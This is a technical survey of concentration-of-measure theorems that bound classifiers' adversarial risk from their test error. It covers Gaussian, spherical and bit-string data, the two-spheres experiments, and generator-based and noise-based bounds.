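# Concentration-of-measure bounds on adversarial risk: deriving vulnerability from ordinary test error, and the perturbation size below which the bounds say nothing

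## Adversarial risk as the size of an enlarged error set

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For instance, an image classifier may label a photograph correctly before the change and wrongly after it, even though the two versions look the same to a person. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, trace the first demonstrations to 2013 and describe how new attacks soon broke most of the defences that followed. These failures raised the question of whether some vulnerability is unavoidable for any model, however it is trained.

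Concentration-of-measure bounds are theorems that derive a classifier's minimum error rate under attack from its error rate on ordinary inputs and the way those inputs are spread over the space of possible inputs. The bounds don't depend on the model's architecture or training, so a deep network and a lookup table with the same test error on the same data have the same bound.

### Inputs, labels and distances

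A classifier is a function h that gives each input x a label h(x). Each input also has a true label c(x). The ordinary risk, err = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input drawn at random from the data distribution. In the examples, err is 1% unless stated otherwise.

The attacker replaces x with a nearby point x′. Defining "nearby" requires a metric, which measures the distance between two inputs, and a budget ε, the largest distance the attacker may move. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) defines the distances mostly used in work on images. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single coordinate. The Hamming distance, which papers on images often call ℓ0, is the number of coordinates that differ, regardless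 of how much.

The choice of distance determines which perturbations a budget allows. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If no pixel is already close to white, raising every pixel by 0.1 moves the image an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, an ℓ2 distance of √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8, and a Hamming distance of 784. Turning a single black pixel white in the original image moves it a distance of 1 under all three measures. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 therefore allows the faint overall brightening but not the single white pixel, while a Hamming budget of 10 pixels allows the white pixel but not the brightening. The size of a budget also needs to be compared with the greatest distance possible. The two most distant images in this space, all black and all white, are √784 = 28 apart in ℓ2, so an ℓ2 budget of 2.8 is a tenth of that maximum.

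### The error set and its enlargement

Collect every input that the classifier gets wrong into one set, E = {x : h(x) ≠ c(x)}. The probability of this error set is err, by definition. Its enlargement E^ε consists of all points within distance ε of some point of E. The adversarial risk is the probability that a random input has a misclassified point within the attacker's reach, and so

adversarial risk = Pr[some x′ in E lies within ε of x] = Pr[x ∈ E^ε].

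Distance is symmetric, so an attacker at x can reach E exactly when x lies within ε of E. Adversarial risk is therefore the probability of E^ε. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) defines adversarial risk this way and requires E^ε to be measurable. When ε = 0, adversarial risk equals err.

The identity is useful because its right-hand side does not involve a classifier. Any reasonable set could be the error set of some classifier, so the lowest possible adversarial risk for a classifier with 1% error is the smallest probability that a set of probability 1% can have after it is enlarged. Finding this minimum is called the isoperimetric problem, and geometers have solved it for several spaces.

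A one-dimensional example shows how much adversarial risk can depend on the shape of E. Let the inputs be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with an ordinary risk of 1% and a budget of 0.05. If the errors fill the stretch from 0 to 0.01, the enlarged set runs from 0 to 0.06 and the adversarial risk is 6%. If they instead form ten slivers of length 0.001, centred at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, each sliver grows to a length of 0.101, neighbouring slivers overlap, and the adversarial risk is 100%. A bound that holds for every classifier has to allow for the arrangement with the lowest adversarial risk, which here puts all the errors at one end of the interval. Choosing the best arrangement lowers the risk a great deal on a line but may lower it very little in high dimension.

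Some results concern the average distance from an input to the nearest error, called robustness, rather than the risk at a fixed budget. On the interval, this average is about 0.49 with the errors in the corner and about 0.025 with the ten slivers. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that robustness is the integral of 1 − Pr[x ∈ E^z] over all budgets z ≥ 0, where Pr[x ∈ E^z] is the adversarial risk at budget z. A lower bound on adversarial risk at every budget therefore gives an upper bound on robustness.

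The definition requires only that a misclassified x′ exist. It assumes an attacker with unlimited computing time and full knowledge of both the classifier and the true labels, neither of which a real attacker has.

### What counts as a successful attack

So far, an attack has counted as successful when the classifier mislabels the altered input, but much of the literature uses other criteria. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorted the definitions then in use by what the prediction on the altered input, h(x′), must differ from. Under the error-region definition, it must differ from the true label of the altered input, c(x′). Under the prediction-change definition, it must differ from the classifier's prediction on the original input, h(x). Under the corrupted-instance definition, it must differ from the true label of the original input, c(x), because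 this definition treats x′ as a damaged copy of x whose original label the classifier should recover.

Diochnos and colleagues compared the three definitions of adversarial risk on a simple learning task where they give different results. Inputs are random strings of 100 bits. Suppose the true label is positive when the first 20 bits are all 1. The learner begins with the rule that all 100 bits must be 1, and drops a bit from the rule whenever a positive training example has a 0 in that position. Only about one string in a million is positive, so a training set of 7,232 strings will almost never contain a positive example, and the learner keeps its starting rule. That rule wrongly requires 80 irrelevant bits to be 1, but it misclassifies only about one string in a million.

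A typical string has around 50 zeros, some 10 of them among the first 20 bits. Both the true label and the prediction are negative. The definitions judge the following attacks differently:

| Starting string and change | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical string; set the 10 zeros among the first 20 bits to 1 | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Typical string; set all 50 zeros to 1 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
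| String whose first 20 bits are all 1, with zeros elsewhere; change nothing | succeeds | fails | succeeds |

In the top row, the true label has become positive but the classifier's prediction has not changed, so the classifier is now wrong. In the middle row, the prediction and the true label have both changed, and the classifier is right about the new string. The bottom row is an ordinary test error that needs no attacker. In the simulations by Diochnos and colleagues, the average number of flips an attacker needed was about half the length of the true rule under the error-region definition and about half the length of the learned rule under the other two. Here that is 10 flips under the error-region definition and 50 under the others.

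If the learner has the true rule, the ranking reverses. The error set and its enlargement are then empty, so error-region risk is zero at any budget. Under the other two definitions the classifier is still fragile, since around 10 flips change its prediction. Diochnos and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the error-region definition. That seems reasonable, because the classifier's prediction changes only when the correct label does.

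The three definitions often agree on photographs. If no permitted change alters the true label, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions coincide, and if the classifier was also right about the original, the prediction-change definition coincides with them. Changes too small to see leave the true label intact, but a large enough budget allows a 3 to be redrawn as an 8, so the definitions cannot be assumed equivalent when a theorem needs a large ε. The error-region definition is hard to apply in practice because it requires true labels for all the altered points, which nobody has. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts the corrupted-instance definition for that reason. Diochnos and colleagues would keep the definition separate from the method of estimating it, and let experimenters use the other two definitions to approximate error-region risk.

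The main theorems in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) use the error-region definition for data on spheres, and those of Diochnos and colleagues use it for bit strings. Mahloujifar and colleagues also use it in their general theorems, and give a version for prediction change in an appendix. The main theorems in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) use the prediction-change definition, and those of Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition.

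This choice determines which set is enlarged. Shafahi and colleagues pick a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the space and enlarge everything outside it. That set already covers at least half of the space, and the resulting bound does not depend on test error. Fawzi and colleagues also work from the shares of the predicted classes. Bounds of this kind apply even to a perfect classifier, but the altered input may truly belong to another class. Only the error-region theorems derive vulnerability from ordinary test error. The underlying geometry is the same, and Mahloujifar and colleagues observe that the proofs of Fawzi and colleagues extend to the error-region setting.

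### Concentration of measure

All these theorems rely on a guarantee that enlarged sets have high probability. A distribution is concentrated with respect to a given metric if every set with at least half of the probability has a small enlargement with almost all of it. Talagrand (1994) remarks in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces* that intuition is a poor guide here because it works only in three dimensions or fewer.

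On a sphere, the effect of enlarging a small error set depends strongly on the dimension. Suppose the errors fill a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface. On an ordinary globe, this cap begins at a latitude of about 78 degrees north, and widening it by 12 degrees raises its share to about 4%. On a sphere in 500-dimensional space, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at about 6 degrees north. By symmetry, another 1% lies below 6 degrees south, and the remaining 98% lies between. Widening the cap by the same 12 degrees therefore raises its share to 99%. Any other error set of the same size grows at least as much. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate the effect with a cap of fixed area that stretches towards the equator as the dimension rises.

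The same thing happens without a curved surface. Take a string of n random bits and let D be the number of bits that an attacker must flip to reach E. Flipping one bit changes D by at most one. A quantity that depends on many independent bits, and only slightly on each, varies little from one random string to the next, so the spread of D is of order √n, although D could in principle range up to n. Since D is zero on the 1% of strings already in E, its typical value cannot be far above √n. In higher dimensions this is a smaller fraction of the string, because √n grows more slowly than n. A typical string of 100 bits might need 10 or 15 flips, a sizeable fraction of its length. A typical string of 10,000 bits needs one or two hundred, which is at most 2%.

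The idea goes back to the French mathematician Paul Lévy, who studied the isoperimetric problem on the sphere and found that caps have the smallest enlargements. Vitali Milman took it up in the early 1970s and, as *Maximal Inequalities and Some Applications* (2022) recounts, used Lévy's estimate for the size of a cap to prove Dvoretzky's theorem, which states, roughly, that high-dimensional convex bodies have slices that are almost perfectly round. According to *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs (Ph.D. thesis)*, the link with probability theorists' own inequalities remained obscure until Milman's papers with Dan Amir and with Mikhail Gromov revived interest. Talagrand then worked out the theory for products of probability spaces, which covers any input whose coordinates are independent. A cluster of papers applied it to classifiers in 2018.

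Data can have many coordinates without being concentrated. Suppose a source produces only ten images of 784 pixels, each with probability 10% and all far apart. Any five of them hold half of the probability, and enlarging that set adds no probability until the budget reaches the distance to the nearest of the other five. Shafahi and colleagues argue on similar grounds that the distribution of the data, rather than its dimension, is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions in their theorems do not include those that generate images or voices.

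Researchers have drawn three conclusions from this. Some hold that in high dimension any appreciable test error makes a classifier vulnerable, so robustness requires reducing that error. Gilmer and colleagues proved this for a synthetic dataset of two spheres and hoped to extend the result. Others hold that the argument does not apply to natural data, because such data do not spread through their space in the way the theorems assume. Still others argue that a bound should start from class overlap instead of test error. Class overlap measures how often inputs of different classes can reach the same point within the perturbation budget, and it matters because no classifier can give that point both labels.

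## The case for unavoidable vulnerability: spheres, Gaussians and bit strings

The argument that test error makes adversarial examples unavoidable is strongest for Gaussian data, data on a sphere and random bit strings. In these spaces, mathematicians know exactly which set of a given probability grows least when it is enlarged, so the lower bound on adversarial risk is the minimum possible. Gilmer and colleagues call vulnerability on the dataset they studied "a logical consequence of the amount of test error observed".

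### Gaussian data

Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution in n dimensions, with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the attacker's budget is an ℓ2 distance. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson, and independently Christer Borell, proved the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality in the 1970s. For any error set E of probability err,

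Pr[x ∈ E^ε] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(err) + ε/σ).

The two sides are equal when E is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For example, the set of all points whose first coordinate exceeds 2.33σ has probability 1%. Enlarging this set by ε moves the boundary to 2.33σ − ε, so its probability becomes Φ(−2.33 + ε/σ). Any other error set of probability 1% grows at least as much.

The table gives the minimum adversarial risk for the usual 1% error and for two more accurate classifiers.

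| Budget | Error 1% | Error 0.1% | Error one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 9% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 2σ | 37% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 3σ | 75% | 46% | 4% |
| 4σ | 95% | 82% | 23% |

With 1% error, the adversarial risk reaches one half at a budget of 2.33σ. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten raises that budget only to 3.09σ.

Whether 2.33σ is a small distance depends on the number of dimensions, n, which does not appear in the inequality. Two independent samples are typically √(2n)·σ apart. In three dimensions that is 2.45σ, so an attacker with a budget of 2.33σ could move one sample almost all the way to another. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions two samples are about 78σ apart, so 2.33σ is 3% of the distance between them.

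The original proofs start from Lévy's theorem that caps grow least on a sphere. Suppose we take a random point on a sphere of radius σ√N in N dimensions, with N far larger than n, and keep only its first n coordinates. Their distribution approaches the Gaussian as N grows. An error set E in n dimensions corresponds to the set of points on the sphere whose first n coordinates fall in E, and in the limit the two sets have the same probability. Moving a point by ε on the sphere moves its first n coordinates by at most ε, so E must grow at least as much as the set on the sphere, which grows at least as much as a cap of the same probability. In the limit, the growth of the cap gives the right-hand side of the inequality.

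If the Gaussian is wider in some directions than in others, the inequality holds with σ equal to the standard deviation in the widest direction. The error set that grows least is then a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to that direction. The bound is therefore weaker for data that vary mostly along a few directions, because 2.33σ can be a large fraction of the distance between two typical samples.

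### Bit strings

For uniformly random bit strings under Hamming distance, Hamming balls grow least among sets of the same size. The ball of radius k around the all-zero string, for example, contains all strings with at most k ones. Harper and Nigmatullin proved in the 1960s how many strings must lie one flip outside a set of a given size. Diochnos and colleagues apply that result once for each flip the adversary is allowed. If the error set has the same probability as a ball of radius k, then the set of strings within r flips of it has at least the probability of a ball of radius k + r.

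For strings of 784 bits, the number of ones has a mean of 392 and a standard deviation of 14. About 1% of strings have 359 ones or fewer, and about half have 392 or fewer. An attacker who can flip 33 bits can therefore move at least half of all strings into an error set that contains 1% of them, whatever the set's shape. With about 65 flips, the attacker can move 99% of strings into it.

For long strings, flipping about (√n/2)·(Φ⁻¹(target) − Φ⁻¹(err)) bits raises the risk from err to a target value. Raising it from 1% to 50% takes about 1.17√n flips. This formula relies on the central limit theorem, so Diochnos and colleagues also prove a looser bound that holds at every length. For the same increase, it gives 1.52√n flips, or 43 for 784 bits.

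In all three spaces, the budget that brings the risk to one half shrinks relative to the distance between typical samples as the dimension rises:

| Data and metric | Set that grows least | Budget in 784 dimensions | Budget in 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere of radius 1, ℓ2 | Cap | 0.083 (6% of typical distance) | 0.042 (3%) |
| Gaussian, ℓ2 | Half-space | 2.33σ (6%) | 2.33σ (3%) |
| Random bits, Hamming | Hamming ball | 33 flips (8%) | 65 flips (4%) |

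These percentages depend on the metric. Two random strings of 784 bits differ in about 392 places, so 33 flips is 8% of the typical Hamming distance. In ℓ2, the same flips cover a distance of √33 ≈ 5.7, which is 29% of the typical distance, √392 ≈ 19.8.

### Trained networks on two spheres

The inequalities give the best that any classifier could do, but a trained network might do much worse. Gilmer and colleagues tested this in 2018 on a dataset simple enough for an exact answer. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere the point is on. A classifier can do this perfectly by measuring the point's distance from the centre.

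In 500 dimensions, a network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million fresh points. Projected gradient descent still found errors. This search repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss. After each step, the point was rescaled to its original length, which kept it on its own sphere and so left its true label unchanged. On the inner sphere, the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error the search found was 0.18, while two random points on that sphere are typically 1.41 apart. The closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

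These errors lay on the data manifold, the region where real inputs occur, contrary to one popular explanation at the time, which held that adversarial examples lie off it. Gilmer and colleagues explained the errors using the geometry of spherical caps. A single coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n. If a network has accuracy p on the inner sphere and all its errors there form a single cap, the cap therefore begins about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n above the equator. They proved that the average distance to the nearest error is at most of this order, however the errors are arranged.

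With 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the formula gives an average distance of 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about 1.6 in a million, which is about 6,000 times lower. At one error in 10 million, the formula allows 0.23, so the measured distance of 0.18 is consistent with a network whose errors were too rare to observe.

They trained 60 networks to see how close each came to the optimum. The networks used three architectures, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and five training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. At several stages of training, they estimated each network's error rate from a million samples and its average distance to an error from 100 attacks. The measured distances were all close to the optimum for the estimated error rate. A few appeared slightly better than the optimum, because an attack may miss the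 nearest error and overstate the distance. The comparison leaves out the most accurate networks because they made too few errors on a million samples to estimate an error rate.

This is good evidence that, on this dataset, the networks' vulnerability did not come from some peculiarity of how they arranged their errors. It leaves open why they made errors at all on a task with a perfect solution. Gilmer and colleagues looked into this with a simpler network that squares its hidden values, so that its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of the 500 axes. The network is perfect exactly when every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. Trained on 50 million points, it was perfect and had no adversarial examples. Trained on one million, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. (The paper gives 325 wrong coefficients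 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ in one place, and 394 and 10⁻¹¹ in another.)

A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so coefficients that are too high and too low average out. An attacker can turn the point towards the axes with wrong coefficients. Training does not reliably remove these errors, because it minimises average loss. When a network that started from a perfect solution was trained further, its average loss fell, but adversarial examples reappeared after 1,000 steps.

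Later work on the same dataset confirmed that robustness is possible on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that makes almost no errors there, with or without an attacker, after training on a modest number of points. It links any two points that are closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41. This connects inner points to one another but leaves outer points isolated, since they are typically 1.84 from each other and 1.64 from inner points. The theorem allows this because it restricts only classifiers that make errors. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) converts an accurate classifier into a robust one. On the two spheres, its guarantee covers smaller perturbations than the optimum, and the shortfall is largest when the original classifier's error rate is far below the acceptable adversarial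 risk.

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that, for the spheres, reducing test error is the only way to make adversarial examples rarer, and that adversarial examples have no distinguishing mark a defence could detect, because nearly every error lies close to some correctly classified point. They then checked whether the first conclusion carries over to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The variance of MNIST images lies mostly in about 100 of 784 directions, so they placed a half-space across the direction of greatest variance, where the Gaussian case suggests that an error set would grow slowly. The half-space contained 1% of the test images, and the average ℓ2 distance to it was 6.59.

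An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3. Another research group's network, trained on perturbed images (adversarial training), had an error rate of 1.4% and an estimated distance of 5.0. That estimate comes from attacks, so the true distance may be lower. Still, the half-space shows that no theorem assuming only a 1% error rate can prove an average distance below 6.59 on MNIST. Robustness on MNIST could therefore improve a great deal without a reduction in test error, and adversarial training seems to have achieved much of that improvement.

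### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi and colleagues applied the Gaussian inequality to images without assuming that the images themselves are Gaussian. They assume that a generative model produces every image in question by drawing a random Gaussian vector z, called the latent vector, and passing it through a smooth network g. In the simplest version, smoothness means that moving z by some distance changes the image by at most L times that distance.

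Their bound concerns changes of prediction, so test error does not enter it. For each predicted class i, take the latent vectors that lead to any other prediction and enlarge that set by η/L. The Gaussian inequality gives the least probability that the enlargement can add. Everything it adds consists of latent vectors in class i that are within reach of another class, and smoothness ensures that the corresponding image needs to change by no more than η. Adding up the classes gives

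Pr[a change of at most η alters the prediction] ≥ Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + η/L) − Φ(aᵢ)],

where aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ) and pᵢ is the share of images that the classifier assigns to class i. With two equally common classes and η = L/2, at least 38% of images are vulnerable. With ten equally common classes the figure is 63%. If no class covers more than half of the images, a budget of 2L makes at least 83% of them vulnerable. When the images are scaled to have the same average length as the latent vectors, that length is about √d for a latent vector with d coordinates, so 2L is a small change if L is much less than √d.

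The bound is exact if g stretches every distance by exactly L and a flat boundary divides the latent space into two classes. Inputs are much more vulnerable when the classes are split into many regions. Fawzi and colleagues consider a latent space divided like a checkerboard into cells of side 1. With 100 latent dimensions and a latent budget of 0.05, at least 99% of inputs are vulnerable on the checkerboard, compared with 4% for a flat boundary between two equal classes.

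They evaluated the bound in 2018 for generators trained on two image collections, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten categories). The table compares the bound with the measured robustness of networks of the time. Each distance is the perturbation size that is enough to change the classification of the most vulnerable quarter of images, as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 length.

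| Network | Test error | Upper bound | Measured, perturbed image must come from the generator | Measured, any perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 on SVHN | 4.2% | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 | 3.9% | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0002 |
| Wide ResNet with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 16% | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

The bound for CIFAR-10 implies that no classifier can withstand perturbations of a tenth of the image's norm on more than three quarters of these generated images. But it explains little of the networks' fragility, because the ordinary Wide ResNet failed at perturbations 500 times smaller than the bound allows, and the adversarially trained one at 50 times smaller.

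Most of the slack in the bound probably comes from the estimate of how smooth the generator is. The bound is much closer to the networks' measured robustness in the latent space, where it doesn't depend on smoothness. With ten equally likely classes, a latent perturbation of 0.16 is enough to change the predicted class for a quarter of the images. A latent vector with 100 coordinates has a typical length of 10, so the bound is 0.016 as a fraction of that length. The measured values are 0.0066 for ResNet-101 on SVHN and 0.0036 for the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10.

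Some of the remaining fragility is also avoidable in principle. Fawzi and colleagues show that a classifier can replace its input with the nearest image the generator could produce, and then label that image. By the triangle inequality, its robustness to arbitrary perturbations is then at least half its robustness to perturbations that stay within the generator's images. For the ordinary Wide ResNet, that fraction was only about a thirtieth.

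The same reasoning partly explains why an attack on one network often works on another. If two classifiers disagree on a fraction δ of the images, the theorem still guarantees perturbations that change both predictions at once, but the guaranteed share of vulnerable images falls by 2δ.

Fawzi and colleagues point out that their bound applies to any classifier, including human vision. So if people resist small perturbations, no smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space can describe natural images. A latent space of 100 dimensions doesn't create this conflict, because its bounds are large enough for human vision to satisfy. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) presents the results of Fawzi and colleagues and of Gilmer and colleagues as special cases of a theorem about concentrated data.

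### Photographs with added noise

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value of a single photograph. The noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution by construction, so the isoperimetric inequality applies to them exactly, without any need to model the distribution of photographs.

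Suppose a network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 photograph when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise moves a typical copy 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 from the original. The inequality implies that at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error, less than a twentieth of the distance the noise typically moves them.

This result applies to the noisy copies, not to the original photograph. For example, a contrived classifier could mislabel only the 1% of noisy copies that lie furthest from the photograph. Noise in 3,072 dimensions moves nearly all copies by about the same distance, so most of them are very close to an error. The clean photograph is about 5.7 from the nearest error, which is further than a typical noisy copy is from the photograph.

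Ford and colleagues therefore studied clean photographs empirically. If the error set near a photograph were a half-space, the nearest error would be at a distance of 2.33 times the noise level at which the error rate reaches 1%. They tested this prediction on networks for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in many more categories. For most test images, the nearest error that projected gradient descent found was at roughly the predicted distance. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

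Errors can still be closer than the half-space model predicts. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, a network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the model predicts a miniature poodle error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. When the attack could produce any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

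Ford and colleagues compared five networks, three for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, with the optimum for noisy copies, where the inequality is a theorem. They included networks trained on clean images, on noisy images and on adversarial ones. For each test photograph, the researchers attacked 1,000 noisy copies and recorded the median distance to an error. All five networks were already close to the optimum for their error rates in noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distances mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

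If networks are already near the optimum, they can become more robust on noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise, and the required reductions are large. Even with noise of standard deviation 0.6, keeping errors more than 5 away from a typical noisy copy requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵. Networks of that period had far higher error rates. One that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of standard deviation 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. If a network misclassifies 22.5% of the noisy copies of a photograph, at least half of the copies lie within 0.11 of an error.

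Ford and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defence also report its accuracy on noisy and otherwise corrupted images. This test would have exposed several published defences that only made errors harder for attacks to find, because they did not improve accuracy in noise. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception to the general pattern. It resisted small ℓ∞ perturbations, apparently because it had learned to round pixel values towards black or white, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

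## The general theorems for concentrated data

For most distributions, nobody knows which error set grows least, so the exact results for spheres, Gaussians and random bits cover few kinds of data. Two general theorems need less information. Mahloujifar and colleagues assume only that every set with at least half of the probability grows quickly, and prove that much smaller sets do too. Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, assumes an inequality about how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

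### From large sets to small error sets

The concentration function α(b) is the largest probability that can remain outside the b-enlargement of a set S, if S has at least half of the probability to begin with:

α(b) = 1 − inf { Pr[x ∈ S^b] : Pr[x ∈ S] ≥ 1/2 }.

For Gaussian data with standard deviation σ, half-spaces grow least, so α(b) = Φ(−b/σ), which falls to 1% at b = 2.33σ. For inputs spread uniformly over the interval from 0 to 1, one half of the interval grows least, so α(b) = 1/2 − b, which falls to 1% only at b = 0.49.

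This definition concerns sets with at least half of the probability, and an error set usually has far less. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that if err is greater than α(b), the adversarial risk at budget b is greater than one half. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the adversarial risk is at most one half. Let S be the complement of E^b, which contains the inputs from which the attacker cannot reach an error. S then has probability at least one half.
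2. By the definition of α, the enlargement S^b has probability at least 1 − α(b), which is more than 1 − err.
3. The error set E has probability err. The probabilities of S^b and E add up to more than 1, so the two sets share some point x.
4. Since x belongs to S^b, it lies within b of a point y in S. But x is an error, so an attacker at y can reach an error, and y cannot belong to S.

Once the enlarged error set has probability above 1/2, the definition of α applies to it. Enlarging the set by a further budget b2 leaves at most α(b2) of the probability outside, so the adversarial risk at budget b + b2 is at least 1 − α(b2).

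With 1% error on Gaussian data, a budget just above 2.33σ raises the risk above one half, and another 2.33σ raises it to 99%. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the same two budgets, so the general theorem is equally strong at those budgets. The theorem is weaker at smaller budgets, where err is below α(b) and it gives no bound beyond the ordinary error. At 2σ, for example, the isoperimetric inequality guarantees a risk of at least 37%.

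The proof does not use the dimension of the space, the shape of the error set or any property of the classifier. The strength of the bound depends on how quickly α falls. The theorem holds on the interval but requires a budget of 0.49, about half the range. If the data consist of ten distant images and the classifier mislabels one, the theorem gives no bound until the budget reaches the distance between images.

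Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that E can be any undesirable event, because the proof uses only its probability. Suppose a classifier for Gaussian data makes one particular mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign, on 0.1% of inputs. Then half of all inputs lie within about 3.09σ of an input that causes that mistake.

The same reasoning bounds the average distance from an input to the nearest error. Choose b1 so that α(b1) is below err. At budgets below b1, the fraction of inputs still out of the attacker's reach is at most 1 − err. At a budget of b1 + z, it is at most α(z). Adding up these fractions over all budgets gives

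average distance ≤ (1 − err)·b1 + ∫₀^∞ α(z) dz.

For Gaussian data with 1% error, the right-hand side is 2.70σ. The true maximum, which a half-space attains, is 2.33σ. Mahloujifar and colleagues also treat an attacker who wants to raise the error only to some target and can leave the most distant inputs alone. The integral then stops at a finite budget.

### Normal Lévy families

To use the theorem, one needs an upper bound on α, and an isoperimetric inequality is only one way of getting it. Mahloujifar and colleagues mention differential geometry, eigenvalues of the Laplacian and martingale methods as others. For many spaces, the resulting bounds have a common form. A sequence of spaces of growing dimension n is a normal Lévy family if there are constants k1 and k2 such that

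α(b) ≤ k1·exp(−k2·b²·n).

Setting the right-hand side equal to err gives the budget at which the adversarial risk reaches one half:

b = √(ln(k1/err)) / √(k2·n).

To raise the risk to 1 − γ, the attacker needs a further √(ln(k1/γ)) / √(k2·n). (The theorem as printed puts both logarithms under a single root, but its proof supports only the sum of two roots. The single root would be too small for Gaussian data. With k1 = k2 = 1/2, it implies that 3.96σ is enough to raise the risk from 1% to 99%, when a half-space reaches only 95% at that budget.)

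These formulas can require larger budgets than the exact α does. For Gaussian data with 1% error, the formula gives 2.80σ for a risk of one half, compared with the exact 2.33σ. In the conference version of the paper, Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier isoperimetric results have better constants, and that Shafahi and colleagues have a tighter analysis for spheres and cubes. What they gain is a longer list of spaces:

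| Inputs | Distribution | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the unit sphere | Uniform | ℓ2, or distance along the surface |
| Points in n-dimensional space | Gaussian, scaled to an average length of 1 | ℓ2 |
| Points in a cube or a ball | Uniform | ℓ2, scaled to a diameter of 1 |
| Rotations of n-dimensional space | Uniform | Hilbert–Schmidt (ℓ2 distance between the matrix entries) |
| Strings of n independent coordinates | Any product distribution | Fraction of coordinates that differ |
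| Orderings of n items | Uniform | Fraction of positions that differ |

The orderings show that concentration does not require independent coordinates. Each item appears exactly once in an ordering, so the item in one position restricts what can appear in the others.

The budget depends on the error rate only through the square root of its logarithm, so even a tiny error rate leaves a classifier vulnerable in high dimension. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that if the error rate falls more slowly than exponentially in n, the budget still shrinks towards zero relative to the size of the space. For example, an error rate of e^(−√n) is about 10⁻²⁴ for n = 3,072. At that rate, the formula for Gaussian data puts half of the inputs within about 10σ of an error, while two typical inputs are 78σ apart.

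Some papers give the critical perturbation budget for this vulnerability as order 1/√n and others as order √n, because they measure distance in different units. In Lévy families, distances are scaled so that two typical inputs are about 1 apart, and the budget is of order 1/√n. The Hamming distance between two random strings is of order n, so the same budget becomes n × 1/√n = √n flips. For Gaussian data with a fixed σ, typical distances are of order √n and the budget is a constant multiple of σ. In all three cases, the budget is of order 1/√n as a fraction of the typical distance.

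In the full version of their paper, Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest that "natural" spaces are more likely than not to be Lévy families. This is an impression they drew from the mathematical examples, and they leave the question of whether images are concentrated to future work.

### Independent coordinates

The strings in the table owe their place to an inequality of Talagrand's. If the n coordinates of an input are independent, every set S satisfies

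Pr[x ∈ S^b] ≥ 1 − exp(−b²/n) / Pr[x ∈ S]

under the Hamming distance. The coordinates can be bits, words, measurements or answers on a form, and each can have its own distribution. The results of Diochnos and colleagues cover only uniformly random bits.

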